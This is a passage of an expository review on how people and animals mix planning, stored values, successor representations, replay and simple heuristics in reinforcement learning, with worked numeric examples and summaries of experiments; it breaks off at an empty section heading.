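Tolman's maze experiments included both kinds of change. In latent learning, only the reward is new, so a rat with good forecasts just has to find out where the reward is. In a detour task, a barrier blocks the usual path. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) explains that this makes stored forecasts wrong even though the reward has not moved. Animals can sometimes solve detours without further practice, so they cannot be relying only on forecasts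 of this kind.

### New rewards and new routes

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people also adapt better to new rewards than to new routes. In the first experiment, 58 people each played 20 short games. In each game, they watched two fixed sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. Then they saw only the last two pictures of each sequence. In eight games, the two rewards had swapped places (reward revaluation). In another eight, the final pictures had swapped, so that each middle picture now led to the other sequence's ending (transition revaluation). Nothing changed in the remaining four games.

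Finally, people rated which starting picture led to more reward. Either swap reversed the correct answer. A learner with stored values would still give the old answer after either swap, because nobody saw the starting pictures again before the rating, while a planner would adapt equally well to both.

People changed their ratings substantially after either swap, but more when the rewards had changed. The gap between the two kinds of swap, calculated from the published test statistics, was about 0.4 standard deviations. Ratings changed about 1.2 standard deviations more after the pictures were swapped than after no change. A learner that relied on the successor representation alone would not have responded to the swapped pictures, so Momennejad and colleagues suggest that people combine this representation with planning. People also took longer to answer after the pictures were swapped than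 after the rewards were, which would be expected if they planned more in those games.

A second experiment, with 88 people in the analysis, addressed the possibility that people simply learn new routes less well than new rewards. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, choosing first between two middle rooms and then between final rooms with different rewards. In one game, a large new reward appeared in a final room that had not been worth choosing before. People learned about it by starting from the middle rooms, and began to choose differently there. The doors had not moved, so they only had to learn about the reward, but their first choice now led to a different final room because their second choice had changed. The successor representation doesn't capture this change either, because its forecasts are based on the old policy.

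People handled this case much as they handled a change of route, and the two conditions did not differ significantly. The odds that they switched their first choice were about 2.2 times as high after a plain change in rewards as after a change in the routes, and about 1.9 times as high as after the change that altered their own later choice. Trouble with learning routes cannot explain that pattern. A planner could produce it by assuming, to save effort, that it would repeat its old choice in the middle room, but that assumption would itself be a stored part of the calculation.

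### How people learn such forecasts

These experiments measured preferences only after learning was over. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) tracked learning as it happened by using reaction times, since people respond faster to what they expect. Participants saw 1,500 cues in a row and pressed the matching key or pair of keys for each. They did not know that a network of 15 cues determined which could follow which. The analysis covered three types of network, with 173, 185 and 177 participants, and many people worked through two of them.

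The successor representation predicted reaction times better than a model that learned only which cue tends to come next. To the researchers' surprise, both did worse than a much simpler model, which predicted cues from how often they had appeared recently, regardless of which cue came just before. The best model combined this recency effect with a successor representation. People therefore seem to forecast several steps ahead, but these forecasts explain less of their behaviour than recency does.

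The study also casts doubt on the usual assumption that forecasts form through the learning rule above, which passes information back one state at a time. After the sequence A, B, C, a learner using this rule has learned that B leads to C, but its forecast at A includes C only after a later visit. A learner with an eligibility trace, a fading record of recently visited states, can connect A with C immediately. A parameter λ sets how long the trace lasts, from 0 for no trace to 1 for the longest. Kahn and colleagues estimated λ at between 0.64 and 0.79, which suggests that learners form their forecasts mostly through traces.

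A more direct check gave a consistent result. People responded about 30 milliseconds faster to a cue if a trace could have linked it to the previous cue. The researchers found no such sign of learning one state at a time, but that comparison had about a sixth as many observations, so it could have missed an effect of the same size.

If the learner discovered the swap on an ordinary trip through the junction, instead of being placed at the levers, a trace would let it start to correct its forecasts at both the lever and the junction from that one trip. Participants pressed the keys they were told to press, so the study does not show whether people use these forecasts to choose.

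### Planning a few steps ahead

A planner that cannot search the whole tree can stop early and use a stored value for the rest, as chess players seem to. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this strategy "plan-until-habit". With a search one step deep, the value of an action is

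Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) [ r + γ max Q_habit(s′,a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation with stored values, Q_habit, on the right-hand side. A search *k* steps deep adds *k* predicted rewards to a stored value discounted by γ^k. At *k* = 0 the learner relies on stored values alone, and if *k* is large enough it plans completely.

A learner that plans one step ahead knows at the junction that left leads to lever A, and it looks up the lever's stored value. If the pellets become worthless in another room, that value is still 10, so the learner turns left. One disappointing press lowers it to 5, which makes turning left worth 4.5. The learner therefore turns right on its second trip, one trip sooner than a learner that has only stored values. If the levers swap foods and the learner discovers this at the levers, it updates both of their values there and turns right as soon as it is back at the junction.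 A learner that uses the successor representation fails in this case.

| Learner | First turn after the pellets become worthless in another room | First turn after the levers swap foods |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | left | left |
| Successor representation | right | left |
| One step of planning, then stored values | left | right |
| Full planning | right | right |

To find out whether people plan this way, Keramati and colleagues added a stage to the two-step task. Participants made two choices in a row, each of which led to one state 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time. Only one of the four final states held a reward, and its location changed about every five trials. Fifteen people had two seconds for each response, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds.

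What someone should do after finding the reward depends on how far ahead they plan. A full planner wants to return to the same final state, someone who plans one step ahead wants to return to the same middle state, and someone with only stored values repeats whatever they did.

| Transitions on the trial that found the reward | Full planning | One step, then stored values | Stored values only |
|---|---|---|---|
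| Usual, then usual | repeat first choice | repeat | repeat |
| Usual, then unusual | switch | repeat | repeat |
| Unusual, then usual | switch | switch | repeat |
| Unusual, then unusual | repeat | switch | repeat |

Both groups showed signs of full planning, and the group with more time showed more of it. The hurried group relied more on the one-step strategy after rewarded trials, but the groups did not differ in this respect after unrewarded trials (p = 0.9), so the simple comparison supports only half of the prediction. Model fitting gave clearer results. A mixture of full and one-step planning best described first choices in both groups, with more weight on one-step planning under time pressure. Nobody seemed to make the first choice from stored values alone.

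Stored values matter to this explanation because the first stage never gave a reward. Someone who looked one step ahead and ignored later steps would have had no preference between the first two options, but people did have preferences. Those who relied more on the one-step strategy for their first choice also relied more on stored values for their second, when only one step was left to plan.

The size of the effect of time pressure is uncertain because each group had fifteen people. The hurried group also completed 500 trials against 350 for the others, and extra practice by itself might increase reliance on stored values. The result does not show that people judged deeper planning not worth the time, as the cost-benefit theory proposes, because 0.7 seconds may be too short to finish a deeper search.

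### Doing the calculation between decisions

In Dyna, a design by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, the learner stores values and updates them after each real step with a model-free rule. Between real steps, it applies the same rule to imagined or remembered ones. With enough of this practice, its stored values come close to those a planner would calculate, and choosing is still as quick as looking up a number.

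In the earlier case where the pellets become worthless, the learner imagines turning left and then pressing lever A before its next trip, with a learning rate of 0.5. The first imagined run lowers the lever's value from 10 to 5 and leaves the turn at 9. The second lowers the turn to 6.75, below the 7.2 for turning right. These two runs replace the two wasted trips, so the learner turns right on its first real trip. If it had imagined the press before the turn, one run would have been enough.

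This works only if the imagined press yields the pellets' new value. An exact replay of an old trip would yield the old value of 10 again, and the learner would learn nothing from it.

Because the order of the steps matters, computer scientists developed a method called prioritised sweeping. When something surprising happens in a state, the learner first updates the states that lead to it. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) looked for a similar process in 24 people in a brain scanner. Participants played thieves searching buildings for money. They first learned a two-stage game, then visited only the second stage. In two of the four rounds, the amounts of money there changed, which reversed the best first choice. The second-stage phase included three 30-second rests.

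The first-stage picture was a face if the second-stage pictures were scenes, and a scene if they were faces. The researchers trained a program to recognise the brain activity that each category produces, then looked for the first-stage category during the rests, when nobody had seen that picture for some time. They left out the first ten seconds of each rest to avoid traces of what people had just seen.

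In the rounds with changed rewards, people with more of this activity were more likely to reverse their first choice afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.54). In the rounds without a change, the correlation was −0.13. People whose brains responded more strongly to surprising rewards, whether good or bad, also showed more replay and more switching, as prioritised sweeping would suggest.

This is still a correlation across 24 people, and the program detected a category of picture, not a remembered sequence of moves. Someone who deliberately thought through the game during the rests would produce the same result. That would be ordinary planning done early and saved for later, much as Haith and Krakauer describe practice. Momennejad and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gershman and others in which changing the rest periods affected how well people solved such problems, which is better evidence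 that rest contributes to solving them.

Replay can correct forecasts as well as values. Russek and colleagues propose a version of the successor representation that updates from replayed experience, so a learner can adapt to a swapped lever or a blocked path before it returns to the start. Wittkuhn, Krippner and colleagues (2024) report a link between replay and these representations in people, in *Replay in Human Visual Cortex is Linked to the Formation of Successor Representations*.

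Replay therefore offers a second explanation of why people partly adapted to new routes in the picture and castle games. They may have corrected their forecasts before the question instead of planning when asked. If so, a longer rest before the question should narrow the gap between how well they adapt to new rewards and how well they adapt to new routes, and hurrying their answers should make little difference. Hurrying should widen the gap if they planned when asked. People answered more slowly after a change of route, which suggests that planning at the time of choice is at least part of the explanation.

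### How many systems there are

A learner can pass the devaluation test using only stored forecasts, and Momennejad and colleagues point out that such forecasts can also explain latent learning and choices in the two-step task. The weight *w* that earlier studies used to measure planning may therefore partly measure stored forecasts. In the redesigned spaceship task, for example, a learner that had stored which planet each ship reaches would make exactly the same choices as a planner.

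Stored forecasts might also explain why raising dopamine made people appear to plan more, although dopamine is better known for the prediction errors that train stored values. Russek and colleagues argue that the same learning machinery, applied to forecasts, could produce much of the behaviour that looks planned. Kahn and colleagues raise the difficulty that a reward error is one number while a forecast needs a separate error for every state, and it is unclear whether dopamine could carry them all. Learners could use eligibility traces to build forecasts without these errors, but the forecasts would then depend less on dopamine, making the explanation less appealing.

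None of the hybrids replaces the older kind of habit, because a rat that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants is not using an up-to-date forecast of the food and its worth. The hybrids do cast doubt on the idea that everything else is full planning. Keramati and colleagues argue that the brain seemed to have two separate systems partly because the tasks were so short. When there are only one or two steps to plan, a person who plans to a limited depth can only appear to plan fully or not at all.

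People also seem to adjust how much they rely on forecasts. In Kahn and Daw (2025), *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, 100 people looked for treasure by choosing one of two islands and then one of two boats there. Between rounds, a random boat came to them and they saw whether it held treasure. A planner values an island by its better boat, so news about one boat matters most when the other is poor. A learner with stored forecasts values an island by the boat it usually picks there, so only news about that boat matters. People's choices showed both patterns.

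The chances of finding treasure changed every 16 to 24 trials. Some changes left the better boat on each island the same, so old forecasts remained useful, and others reversed which boat was better. The estimated weight on forecasts, as opposed to planning, was 0.60 after changes that left the better boat the same and 0.34 after reversals. The weight was lower after reversals for 93 of the 100 people, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimation method pulls each person towards the group average. The result extends the reliability idea to forecasts, since people used them less when they had just proved wrong.

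### Whether a mixture could ever be wrong

A theory that allows several strategies in any proportion can fit any pair of results on the two tests, because the four learners at the junction cover every combination of passing and failing. Suppose people make 70% of the ideal adjustment to a change in rewards and 40% to a swap. A mixture of 40% full planning, 30% successor representation and 30% stored values fits exactly. If the two percentages were reversed, the same mixture with one-step planning in place of the successor representation would fit just as well. The fit alone is therefore no evidence that people use any of these strategies.

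If people combine planning with the successor representation, they should adapt no better to new routes than to new rewards, and they should have the same trouble when their own later choices change as when the route does. The castle experiment could have contradicted either prediction but did not. Its results also count against one-step planning as a full explanation, at least in that game. People had already relearned what the middle rooms were worth, so looking one step ahead should have worked equally well after every kind of change.

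The study of time pressure addressed the problem by fitting every combination of its candidate strategies and penalising those with more parameters. But it did not include a learner with stored forecasts, so it could not show whether one would have fitted better. An omission like this can change the conclusion. In the reaction-time study, the successor representation looked like the best account until the researchers added a model based only on recency.

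A model that predicts choices correctly may still not identify the mechanism behind them. Kahn and Daw refitted the choices of their treasure hunters with a model that has no separate planner. It performs a single calculation that starts from stored forecasts and corrects them, more or less thoroughly, towards the answer that full planning would give. On this task the model behaves almost exactly like a mixture of two systems, and it reproduced the shift away from forecasts after they had proved wrong. The two accounts differ in how much brain activity planning should require. In the single calculation, coming closer to full planning requires larger and more precise numbers, which might take more nerve impulses to represent. Recordings of brain activity could therefore distinguish between the accounts when choices cannot.

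## The view that simple rules can beat planning when data or memory is scarce

In most of the theories so far, stored answers save the time or effort of planning. Two other arguments for simple rules would hold even if planning took no time or effort. The first is that a learner whose memory limits it to a little information about its situation may do best with a rule that ignores the rest. The second is that a planner with little data about the world will misjudge it, and a cruder rule may make fewer mistakes.

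### The price of attending to the situation

Suppose a learner meets four situations equally often. Action A is right in three of them and action B in the fourth. The right action earns 1 and the wrong action earns 0. If the learner always takes A, it earns 0.75 on average without knowing which situation it is in. To earn 1 every time, it has to tell the fourth situation from the other three.

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, measure this dependence by the mutual information between situations and actions, which they call policy complexity:

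I(S;A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log₂ [ π(a|s) / P(a) ]

P(s) is how often situation *s* occurs, π(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes action *a* in *s*, and P(a) is how often it takes *a* across all situations. Under the exact policy, the learner takes A 75% of the time. Each choice of A counts for log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits and each choice of B for log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. The average is 0.81 bits per choice. A policy that always takes A uses 0 bits.

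Policy compression means choosing the policy that gives the most reward after subtracting a penalty λ for each bit it uses. The exact policy earns 0.25 more than always taking A but uses 0.81 more bits, so it is the better of the two only if λ is less than 0.25/0.81, or about 0.31. Lai and Gershman also describe the problem as maximizing reward under a fixed limit on bits, which leads to the same policies because each limit corresponds to a value of λ.

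### Why common actions spread

The learner can also attend to the situation partially. At the best policy, it cannot gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. This means that Q(s,a) − λ log₂[π(a|s)/P(a)] must be equal for all the actions it uses in a situation. (Changing the policy also changes P(a), but those effects cancel out.) Rearranging gives

π(a|s) ∝ P(a) × 2^(Q(s,a)/λ)

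The first factor favours actions that the learner often takes in other situations, and the second favours actions that earn more in the present one. Because P(a) depends on the policy, a modeller guesses P(a), calculates the policy, recalculates P(a), and repeats until neither changes.

With a penalty of about 0.32 per bit, the second factor favours the right action by nine to one. The table compares the resulting policy with three others.

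| Policy | Correct where A is right | Correct where B is right | Reward | Bits | Reward minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Compressed | 97.5% | 67.5% | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Nine to one everywhere, ignoring P(a) | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Exact | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The compressed policy takes A 81% of the time, although A is right only 75% of the time. It makes most of its mistakes in the one unusual situation. The policy in the third row spreads its mistakes evenly and earns just as much, but it needs more information. If the penalty per bit is more than about 0.63, the learner does best to ignore the situation and always take A.

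Compression gives a reason for repeating actions, whereas the habit rule of Miller and colleagues only describes the repetition. Their habit strength measures how often the learner has taken an action in one situation, but P(a) measures how often it has taken that action across all situations. Compression therefore predicts that a common action will spread to situations where the learner has rarely taken it.

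Repetition can also be useful because it makes up for poor learning. In simulations based on mouse behaviour, *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* reports that the animals' tendency to repeat choices earned close to the most reward possible, given how they learned from reward. A simulated mouse that gave rewards more weight and learned from them more slowly earned even more, and repetition no longer helped it. The benefit of repetition in these simulations is therefore not evidence of a limit on memory.

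### Do people lean on common actions?

Lai and Gershman tested the prediction on 200 people, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. Each person did three tasks.

In one task, people saw one picture 90 times and two others 30 times each. When they made mistakes on the rarer pictures, they tended to press the key that was right for the common picture, although the other wrong key was rewarded just as often. This preference was small, at 0.25 standard deviations for one rare picture and 0.15 for the other, and it was absent when all the pictures were equally common.

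In another task, one key was always rewarded for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second key that was always rewarded. People favoured the shared key over the equally good alternative by about 0.3 standard deviations. The theory predicts a much stronger preference, because pressing the shared key every time earns the maximum reward and uses no bits of information about the pictures. Anyone who knew the rewards and cared at all about using less information should have pressed only that key. People's policies were only 0.2 standard deviations simpler than in a version where each picture had its own key. Lai and Gershman acknowledge that most people fell short of the best trade-off between reward and complexity.

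In the remaining task, people under time pressure had one second for each response instead of two. The same key was always rewarded for two of the three pictures, and a different key was best for the third. Under time pressure, people pressed the shared key more often for the third picture, where it was only second best, but they made no more of the corresponding mistakes on the other two. General carelessness should have increased both kinds of mistake.

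People could favour the shared key for reasons other than memory limits. They may try a key on one picture because it has just worked for another. Under time pressure, they may also press a frequent key because they can prepare that movement quickly. The experiment also could not show whether people had a limited capacity or had decided how much effort to make. Either would explain why people with complex policies in one task tended to have them in the others (correlations of 0.43 to 0.57).

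The results suggest another source for some of the repeated mistakes that Collins found. If one key is right for several pictures, people may keep pressing it wrongly for the others because it is common, rather than because each mistake strengthens its link to that particular picture. Lai and Gershman found this bias when they reanalysed an earlier experiment with 40 people, and it grew slightly, though unevenly, with the number of pictures.

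### Slow choices without planning

If reading each bit takes time, people with more complex policies, whose choices depend more on the situation, should respond more slowly. They did in all three of Lai and Gershman's tasks, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. This is only weak evidence that reading the bits causes the delay, because careful people might both take longer and make better use of what they see.

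Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to tasks with several steps. Their simulated learner stores values and does no planning. After each move, it reduces the reward according to how far its choice departed from its usual mix of actions. They define the learner's reaction time as a constant plus the average size of this departure in the current state.

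Wu and Sims tested the learner on two grids, one with holes to avoid and the other with a cliff. A larger penalty on complexity led to simpler policies, lower rewards and faster reactions. The faster reactions follow from how reaction time is defined, so they don't support the theory. The more useful prediction is that, even with a large penalty, the learner stays slow near holes and on the narrow path above the cliff, where a mistake greatly reduces reward and the usual move may be wrong. Wu and Sims did not compare these reaction times with human data.

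If people behave like this learner, a slow response need not mean that they are planning. Keramati and colleagues took pauses at a junction as a sign of search, but this learner would pause at a dangerous junction without searching. Experimenters could separate the explanations by making the outcome harder to work out while keeping the correct actions the same, which should slow people down only if they are planning.

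The same distinction limits what policy compression can explain. Mutual information measures how much behaviour depends on the situation, regardless of the process that produced the behaviour. A planner that searches a huge tree but always turns left has a policy of zero bits. Compression explains why a learner might use a simple policy, but the learner could still arrive at that policy by planning.

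### A short description of behaviour

Mutual information is also a poor measure of how much a learner has to store. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely situations, and action A is right in half of them and action B in the other half. The exact policy uses one bit per choice, whether or not the assignment follows a pattern. A short rule is enough if A is right in every odd-numbered situation, but if the assignment is arbitrary, the learner needs a list of about 1,000 entries.

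Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, therefore measure complexity by description length, the number of bits needed to write a policy down. Their learner has two policies, a simple default π₀ and a more detailed policy π that has the final say. It maximises

average reward − λ [ L(π₀) + L(π|π₀) ]

L(π₀) is the length of the default's description, and L(π|π₀) measures how far the detailed policy departs from the default. In the example with four situations, if the default cannot depend on the situation, the default closest to the exact policy gives A a probability of 0.75. The exact policy departs from it by 0.81 bits on average, which is the mutual information again. A default that included the exception for B would reduce this departure to zero, but its description would be longer.

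Moskovitz and colleagues built the two policies as neural networks of the same size with the same inputs. They added noise to the default network's connections and rewarded it for tolerating more noise, which limits how much detail it can hold. In one simulation, the learner had to walk to whichever of two goals a cue indicated, and one goal was cued more often. After training, it reached both goals. When they disabled the detailed network, the learner ignored the cue and always walked to the more frequent goal.

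The simulations also reproduced an effect of long practice. When food began to arrive whether or not the learner pressed a lever, a learner with more training kept pressing for longer. By then the default policy had learned to press, and the detailed policy was penalized for departing from it. The default resembles the stored actions described by Miller and colleagues, except that it learns from the probabilities in the detailed policy instead of the individual actions taken.

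These results show that one principle can produce several familiar patterns, but Moskovitz and colleagues aimed to match the direction of each effect, not its size. Some matches also depended on the settings. In the two-step task, the networks divided neatly into a planner and a model-free learner only for certain penalty weights, and most other settings produced a mixture.

They keep the default simple because the learner's experience of a new task is limited, so a simple default would help even if storage were unlimited. It keeps what many tasks have in common and leaves out the details of each. When they trained the learner on some goals in a grid and then gave it new ones, it found the shortest routes sooner than a learner with no penalty for complexity.

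### Why a wrong model can predict better

Statisticians explain this advantage by dividing the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the average prediction, over many possible samples of data, would be from the truth. Variance is how much the predictions would change from one sample to another. Noise is the randomness that no method can predict.

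Suppose a lever is worth 10 in the morning and 9 in the afternoon, and individual rewards vary around these values with a variance of 16. A rat could keep a separate average for each half of the day. With *n* presses in each half, each average would be unbiased and have a variance of 16/n. The rat could instead ignore the time of day and keep one average. That average would center on 9.5, which is off by 0.5 in each half, a squared bias of 0.25. But it would use twice as many presses, so its variance would be only 8/n.

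| Presses in each half of the day | Squared error with two averages | Squared error with one average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.25 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The table leaves out the noise, which is the same for both methods. Until the rat has pressed the lever 32 times in each half of the day, it estimates the lever's value more accurately by ignoring the real difference between the two halves. Further calculation with the same presses would not make the two separate averages more accurate.

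*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) shows the same effect with curves fitted to 30 noisy temperature readings. The true pattern was a cubic curve, which a quadratic cannot match. But the quadratic predicted new readings better than a degree-ten curve, which is flexible enough to match the true pattern but also fits the noise.

### Deciding on a single cue

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that people's rules of thumb can succeed for this reason. Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The person goes through a list of yes-or-no cues, for instance whether the city has a football team in the top league:

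1. Look at the cues in order of validity, the proportion of correct answers a cue gives when it distinguishes between two items.
2. Stop at the first cue that is positive for one item and negative for the other.
3. Choose the item with the positive value.

Take-the-best decides on the first cue that distinguishes the options and ignores later ones. Ignoring them doesn't change the choice if each cue outweighs all later cues combined. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, take-the-best always gives the same answer as adding up the weighted cues. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, it chooses wrongly when the first cue favors one option and the other two favor the alternative, because those two together should outweigh the first.

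Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the take-the-best rule with multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue, on 20 datasets from fields such as biology and economics. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was on average more accurate on new ones. The rule used 2.4 cues per decision, while regression used 7.7.

Chater and colleagues later compared methods on the city task and found that neural networks and other complex methods did better than take-the-best once they had enough training examples. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that the test cases included the training cases, which favours methods that memorise. When Brighton tested the methods only on new cases, take-the-best did better than the other methods at every sample size.

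Take-the-best's advantage comes partly from how it orders the cues. It judges every cue from all the pairs. A more thorough version would recalculate each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. If the first cue settled 12 of 20 pairs, the thorough version would judge the second cue from the remaining 8, so its order would depend more on chance. When Brighton replaced the simple order with the thorough one, accuracy on the city task fell to about the level of the complex methods.

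But the thorough version predicted better than the simple order in one artificial environment that Gigerenzer and Brighton built, where the cues were unrelated to each other. Neither version had much bias, so nearly all the difference came from variance. Simplicity therefore doesn't guarantee low variance, and it is hard to tell in advance which environments suit the rule.

Even where take-the-best works well, people may not use it. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes the claim that most people rely on such heuristics and criticises the reanalysis of experimental data used to support it. The comparisons also provide little direct evidence about planning, because regression and neural networks predict a quantity without working out the consequences of actions.

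### Ignoring information or giving it less weight

A learner can also give a piece of information partial weight. In the lever example with 32 presses in each half of the day, the separate estimates and the shared average both have a squared error of 0.50. If the rat instead sets each estimate halfway between the shared average and the separate estimate, the error falls to 0.375.

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2017) makes this point about heuristics in general. A prior is what a learner assumes before seeing the data, and a strong prior takes a lot of data to overturn. In an earlier abstract, Parpart and colleagues report a proof that certain Bayesian models turn into take-the-best and tallying (counting the cues in favour of each option) as their priors grow extreme. Models with priors of intermediate strength outperformed the heuristics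 in all their simulations. Parpart and colleagues conclude that heuristics succeed because they approximate the actual structure of the environment, not because they are simple.

This is consistent with Gigerenzer and Brighton's finding that a heuristic can beat a method that uses all the information, but it weakens their claim that people would gain nothing from complex strategies even if these took no time or effort. A learner who could calculate without effort could keep every cue and give the unreliable ones less weight.

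Down-weighting still requires choosing the weights. Halfway was the best compromise for the rat only because the true difference between morning and afternoon was 1. With four presses in each half of the day, the ideal compromise has an error of 2.22, hardly better than the 2.25 from ignoring the time. A rat that had to estimate the weight from those few presses could easily end up with a larger error than if it had ignored the time. Down-weighting helps most clearly when the learner has a moderate amount of data, or good reason to expect a certain kind of environment.

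### Planning less far with a poor model

Limited data causes errors in planning that grow with the number of steps. Suppose each predicted step has a 5% chance of going wrong, and a prediction that goes wrong stays wrong. A prediction ten steps ahead is then correct 60% of the time, and one twenty steps ahead only 36%.

Discounting determines how much these errors matter. If each step has a small probability ε of going wrong, the reward *t* steps ahead has a probability of at most tε of being wrong. With rewards of at most 1, the total discounted error is then at most

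Σ γ^t tε = εγ/(1 − γ)²

Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases this limit 45 times, from 2ε to 90ε, while the greatest total reward, 1/(1 − γ), increases only five times, from 2 to 10. A planner that looks further ahead therefore has more to gain, but its possible error grows much faster than its possible reward.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, worked out what this means for choosing a horizon. Their planner knows the rewards but estimates the transition probabilities from *n* samples of each action in each state, then plans as if the estimates were correct. Its performance counts with a discount factor γ_e, but it may plan with a smaller γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it loses no more than this compared with the best policy:

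R_max (γ_e − γ) / [(1 − γ_e)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] √[ ln(2|S||A||Π_γ|/δ) / 2n ]

R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, which disappears when γ equals γ_e. The second is the loss from poor estimates, which shrinks with more data and grows as the planner looks further ahead.

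The number of policies that could be optimal links this result to bias and variance. When γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the planner takes the same actions whatever transitions it estimates from its data. As γ rises, that number grows, and chance features of the sample have more influence on which policy the planner picks. A short horizon restricts the planner much as a simple curve restricts someone fitting temperatures. The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, but Jiang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a shorter horizon can produce a better policy when the planner has little data.

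A single choice in a maze shows how this can happen. Turning left gives a reward of 3 immediately. Turning right gives only a later reward, which is 2 in three out of four mazes and 4 in the rest. The planner has one estimate of the later reward, which is equally likely to be 2 too low, correct or 2 too high.

| How the learner chooses | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Looks only at the immediate reward | 0.25 |
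| Plans ahead and trusts its one estimate | 0.33 |
| Plans ahead and trusts the average of three such estimates | 0.15 |
| Plans ahead from one estimate, allowing for its likely error | 0.17 |

The short-sighted learner always turns left, which is wrong in one maze out of four. The trusting planner is wrong a third of the time with one estimate, so it does worse than the short-sighted learner, but it does better with three estimates.

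This is compatible with Daw and colleagues' argument that planning has the advantage when data are scarce, because the two papers make different comparisons. Daw and colleagues compared planning with stored values, which need even more data, while Jiang and colleagues compared long and short plans based on the same model. An animal new to a maze may do better to plan than to rely on values it has barely begun to learn, and better still to plan only a few steps ahead. The two papers also deal with different errors. Unlimited calculation would remove the search noise in Daw and colleagues' model, but it would not correct errors caused by planning from a wrong model.

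### If calculation were free

Unlimited calculation would not remove a limit on how much information about the situation can reach the learner's choice. A person who could instantly work out the best key for every picture would still have to recognise the picture and turn it into a key press. In the example with four situations, if the step from picture to key press can carry only 0.34 bits, the best policy still gets B wrong about a third of the time. Unlimited calculation would remove the reason to compress only if the penalty on each bit stood for the effort of calculating with it.

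Unlimited calculation does not supply missing data either, so a short horizon could still beat a long one for any planner that treats its estimates as correct. The planner in the last row of the table uses calculation to allow for errors in its estimate. It knows how often the later reward is high and how large the errors are, so it turns right only when the estimate is 6. In general, a learner with unlimited calculation could consider every model that fits its data, weight each by its probability, and choose the action with the highest average reward. If its prior assumptions were correct, no simple rule could do better on average.

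The planner's advantage depends on those assumptions. A planner that wrongly believed the later reward to be high in most mazes would turn right too often, and could do worse than one that never looked ahead. A planner can calculate what its prior implies, but it can't tell by calculation alone whether the prior suits the world it is in. A simple rule that suits that world may therefore beat even a planner with unlimited time.

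## Which problems have a short rule, and what rules cost to keep

Every view so far requires a learner to be able to store a usable answer. This is easy at a junction with two levers, because one number or one action per turn is enough. In a larger world, a learner meets too many situations to store an answer for each, so it needs a short rule that works across many of them. Some simple worlds have no such rule, but many of the games researchers use to test learning programs are much easier. Even a good rule takes time to check, and a learner with too many rules can be slower than one that just plans.

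### A simple world with a complicated policy

*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) describes a world whose state is a single number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles the number and drops anything before the decimal point, so 0.4 becomes 0.8 and then 0.6. The learner gets a reward of 1 whenever the number is at least a half. At each step it can let the doubling happen, or also add 2^−N for a slightly smaller reward, where N is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

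In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the reward depends on the first digit. Suppose N is 4, so the learner can add 1/16 after doubling. This changes the fourth digit of the new number, which was the fifth digit of the old one. The best policy is to add 1/16 if the fifth digit is 0 and do nothing otherwise. Adding 1/16 turns that 0 into a 1 before it reaches the front. The number 0.4 is 0.01100110… in binary. Its fifth digit is 0, so the learner should accept the penalty for adding 1/16 and move to 0.8625 instead of 0.8.

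As the number rises from 0 to 1, its fifth digit changes every 1/32, so the best action alternates across 32 short segments. In general there are 2^(N+1) segments, which is 2,048 when N is 10 and about two million when N is 20. But for any N, three straight lines are enough to describe what each action does to the number. The segments multiply because every doubling enlarges small differences, until two numbers that began almost equal need opposite actions.

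A standard neural network's output is made of straight-line pieces. With a fixed number of layers, the network would need exponentially many units to represent this policy. Any policy made of such pieces needs exponentially many of them to reach even 92% of the best possible reward, so approximating the best policy doesn't help much.

Yet the policy can be stated in one sentence: read digit N + 1 and accept the charge if it is 0. This policy would be easy for a learner that could see binary digits. The length of a rule therefore depends on what the learner can perceive and calculate with.

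Planning a few steps ahead reduces how much the learner has to store. Dong and colleagues prove that with *k* steps of search, stored values with 2^(N−k+1) pieces are enough to choose perfectly. Each extra step halves that number but roughly doubles the time a simple search takes. When N is 10, three steps reduce the number of pieces from 2,048 to 256, and the search takes about eight times as long.

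### Good actions without good values

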